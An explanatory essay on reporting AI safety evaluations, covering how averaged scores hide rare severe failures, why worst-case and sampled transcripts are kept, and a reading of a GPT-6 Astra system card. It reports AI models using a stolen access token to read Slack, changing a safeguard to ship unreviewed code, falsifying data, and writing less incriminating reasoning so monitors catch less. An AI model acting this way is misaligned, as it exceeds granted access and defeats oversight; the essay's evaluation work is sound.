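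Averaging can still hide a rare case in the safety runs. In one analysis, a model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's mean rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. A cluster with one conversation rated 5 and 199 rated 1 would have a mean of 1.02, so it wouldn't appear in the published chart, which leaves out clusters with means below 1.75. Listing each cluster's highest rating next to its mean would reveal such cases.

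According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's more recent monitoring checks all of the model's work that involves tools. Inside the company, the monitor can alert staff, who can stop the work. Because it doesn't depend on finding similar cases, a severe case that has happened only once can still trigger an alert, provided that the monitor recognises it.

### Fixed categories and written digests

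A developer can draw up a list of categories in advance and have a classifier assign each response to one, instead of deriving clusters from the data. A response that is the only one in its category still appears in the table, as a count of one. But a new kind of failure may not fit any category, so the developer has to update the list regularly. OpenAI expanded its list of misaligned behaviours from 6 categories to 11 for the GPT-6 Astra report.

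Category counts also omit severity. Ten cases of deception might all be slight overstatements, or they might include one in which the model covered up the deletion of a database. A table with a row for each category and a column for each severity level shows both and takes up little more space.

A written summary is easier to read than a table but can leave out more. If a model summarises 50 random responses by Model B, there is only about a 2.5% chance that those 50 include any of the five that scored 100. If it summarises all 10,000 in batches and then merges the batch summaries, it will read those five, but it will probably still leave them out if asked for the main themes. It is safer to ask for two summaries, one covering typical responses and one covering the 50 highest-scoring ones. If the model cites a response ID for every claim, readers can check the claims against the responses.

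Using one family of models for every step also risks repeating the same mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in that report came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to Clio, in which Claude models summarise the conversations, describe the clusters and check the descriptions. If the models all tend to miss the same kind of harm, the later steps won't catch what the earlier ones missed.

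### Keeping transcripts beside the summary

An evaluator can avoid most of these losses by keeping some of the original texts. The simplest rule is to keep the k responses with the highest severity scores. With k = 10, this keeps all five of B's responses that scored 100 and five of the 50 that scored 40. The evaluator should choose those last five at random, because software that breaks ties by position in the file may take them all from the same group of prompts.

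When a test tries each prompt several times, one bad prompt can fill the whole list of worst responses. Keeping only the worst response to each prompt prevents this, but the evaluator should also record how many other responses to that prompt were equally severe.

Reading the worst-scored responses can show that the judge was too harsh, but not that it was too lenient. To check for leniency, the evaluator also needs a random sample from each severity band, with the sampling rate recorded. Suppose they keep 20 of the 8,000 Model A responses scored 0, a rate of one in 400. If a reader finds that one of the 20 is harmful, the estimate is about 400 harmful responses among the 8,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 2,000. A sample this small can reveal a judge that misses many harmful responses, but not one that misses a few cases in ten thousand.

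Without the sampling rates, readers of a folder with 20 responses from each of four bands could conclude that a quarter of A's responses scored 40, when the true share is 0.5%.

The evaluator can draw the random sample while responses are still arriving. The system stores the first 20 responses in each band. When a later response arrives, the nth in its band, the system stores it with probability 20/n, replacing one of the 20 stored responses at random. At any point, every response that has arrived in the band is equally likely to be among those stored.

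Each transcript should include the full conversation, the system prompt, the model version, the temperature, the score and the judge's explanation. For an agent, the transcript should also include the agent's actions and their results, because the final message may not mention the harm.

### What the reports on GPT-6 Astra give

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two safety documents, a short overview and a long system card. The seven points of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are mostly comparisons in words, such as "significantly more robust". The one measured comparison concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the numbers behind this and many other results:

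| Result, Astra against Sol | Kind of figure | Sample size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flags in the overview: roughly half as many | Ratio | Over 54,000 tasks | None |
| The same flags in the card: 34 against 73 | Count and rate | 54,218 tasks | Four, paraphrased |
| Hijacked by hidden instructions within 15 attempts: 8.5% against 27.0% | Average chance of at least one failure | 1,810 attacks | None |
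| Falsified data in a research task: 0.17% against 36% | Rate | 10,000 and 100 runs | None |
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks: 3.0% against 8.0% | Rate | Not stated | None |

None of these results is an average of severity scores, and the card often reports results by category. The result for hidden instructions is the closest to a worst case, because it counts a failure in any of several attempts. The card gives no interval in its text for any of the five results, although it gives 95% intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts.

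Readers can calculate some of the missing intervals themselves. If the tasks are independent, Astra's 34 flags correspond to a rate of between 43 and 88 per 100,000 tasks, and Sol's 73 flags correspond to between 106 and 169. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the reduction is less certain and could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI's monitor also has a higher severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received a flag at that level, but by the rule of three, Astra's rate could be up to about 5.5 per 100,000.

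The intervals don't cover errors by the monitor, which matter more here. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the monitor's catch rate for severe actions was only 47% as high for Astra as for Sol, that would explain the whole drop in flags. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When the researchers left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, which is some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the drop.

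The four paraphrased examples show what a severe flag means better than the rate does. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it changed a safeguard so it could put unreviewed code into a live product. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI chose these four from the 34, so readers can't tell whether they are typical or the worst.

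The office tasks show why a published rate needs a sample size. With the default instructions, Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%. If this means none in 300 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 1%, while none in 30,000 would put it below 0.01%. Because of rounding, 0.0% can also mean any rate below 0.05%. The default instructions lowered Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, but its rate of service disruptions rose from 0.0% to 0.3%. Without the sample size, readers can't judge whether that rise was due to chance.

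Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, measured how often the models falsified data and reported its sample sizes, which makes its results easier to interpret. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives an interval from 0.10% to 0.27%. It never did so in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause. Apollo cautions that these low rates aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often showed that it knew it was being tested and Apollo had only three days.

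The card also reports a test in which OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of the hardest cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Some reports condense a whole assessment into a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". A verdict can reflect evidence that no single rate captures. But unless the report also gives counts, readers can't compare "very low" with the level of risk they would accept. Two developers may also use the same words for different levels of risk.

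### Reasons for withholding responses

Developers have good reasons not to publish every response. Real conversations contain personal information, and removing names doesn't always make them anonymous. A list of the worst responses may also be the most dangerous part of a test, since a response can be rated among the worst because its instructions would work. Published test prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on those prompts without being safer on others.

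Tamkin and colleagues also mention commercial pressure, because competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage data. This is a weaker reason to withhold responses to test prompts, which reveal little about customers.

None of these objections applies with much force to the scores. A developer can publish how many responses reached each severity level without exposing a user or a recipe. The texts are harder, but several partial remedies exist:

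- **Paraphrase.** The four Astra examples reveal no code or credentials. But a reader has to trust OpenAI that the users hadn't given permission earlier in the conversation.
- **Redaction.** The developer can remove the working details of a dangerous answer and leave the request, the structure of the answer and the judge's explanation. This shows what kind of failure occurred, but outsiders can't check whether the instructions would have worked.
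- **Retired prompts.** A developer can publish prompts and responses after it has stopped using them, and keep the current ones private. The published texts will then be somewhat out of date.
- **Access for outsiders.** Selected evaluators can read the originals under a confidentiality agreement. The public has to rely on their account, and short visits limit what they can check.
- **A published hash.** The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file of transcripts on the day of the report. If an auditor or court later obtains the file, the hash will show whether anyone has changed it, though not whether it was complete in the first place.

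Regulators can also require confidential samples. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers who sign it to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show what a test looks like and how the model usually responds, but they are a poor way to find a tail. Five random responses from Model B would include one of its five worst only about 0.25% of the time. The code also asks for particular transcripts that matter for understanding a risk, but largely leaves developers to identify them. A fixed rule, such as requiring the ten highest-scoring transcripts, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

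### A one-table record for Models A and B

A short record can preserve the tail. The table below covers the full tests of A and B, with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the rates. The CVaR and its standard errors come from the calculations of averages over the worst cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scored | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean severity | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Scores of 10 or more | 2,000 (19.2%–20.8%) | 1,955 (18.8%–20.3%) |
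| Scores of 20 or more | 500 (4.58%–5.45%) | 505 (4.63%–5.50%) |
| Scores of 40 or more | 50 (0.37%–0.66%) | 55 (0.41%–0.72%) |
| Scores of 100 | 0 (0%–0.037%) | 5 (0.016%–0.117%) |
| CVaR, worst 1% (standard error) | 30 (1.4) | 34 (2.3) |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% (standard error) | 40 (see below) | 70 (13.4) |
| Ten worst scores | 40 ten times | 100 five times, 40 five times |
| Transcripts kept: worst | 10 | 10 |
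| Transcripts kept: random, from scores of 0 | 20 of 8,000 | 20 of 8,045 |
| Random, from scores of 10 | 20 of 1,500 | 20 of 1,450 |
| Random, from scores of 20 | 20 of 450 | 20 of 450 |
| Random, from scores of 40 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The models look alike down to the row for scores of 40 or more and differ in the next row. The table omits A's standard error for the worst 0.1% because it is zero, which would be misleading. The interval for scores of 100 better indicates what the test of A may have missed.

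The random draws come from all the responses at each level, including any already among the ten worst, so an evaluator keeps at most 90 transcripts per model, less than 1% of the test. The evaluator should also record how many different prompts the test used, because the intervals should be wider if many of the prompts were related.

Someone should read the ten worst transcripts before anyone relies on the table. The transcripts might reveal judge errors, repeated failures on one prompt or five separate problems, and the developer would need to respond differently in each case.
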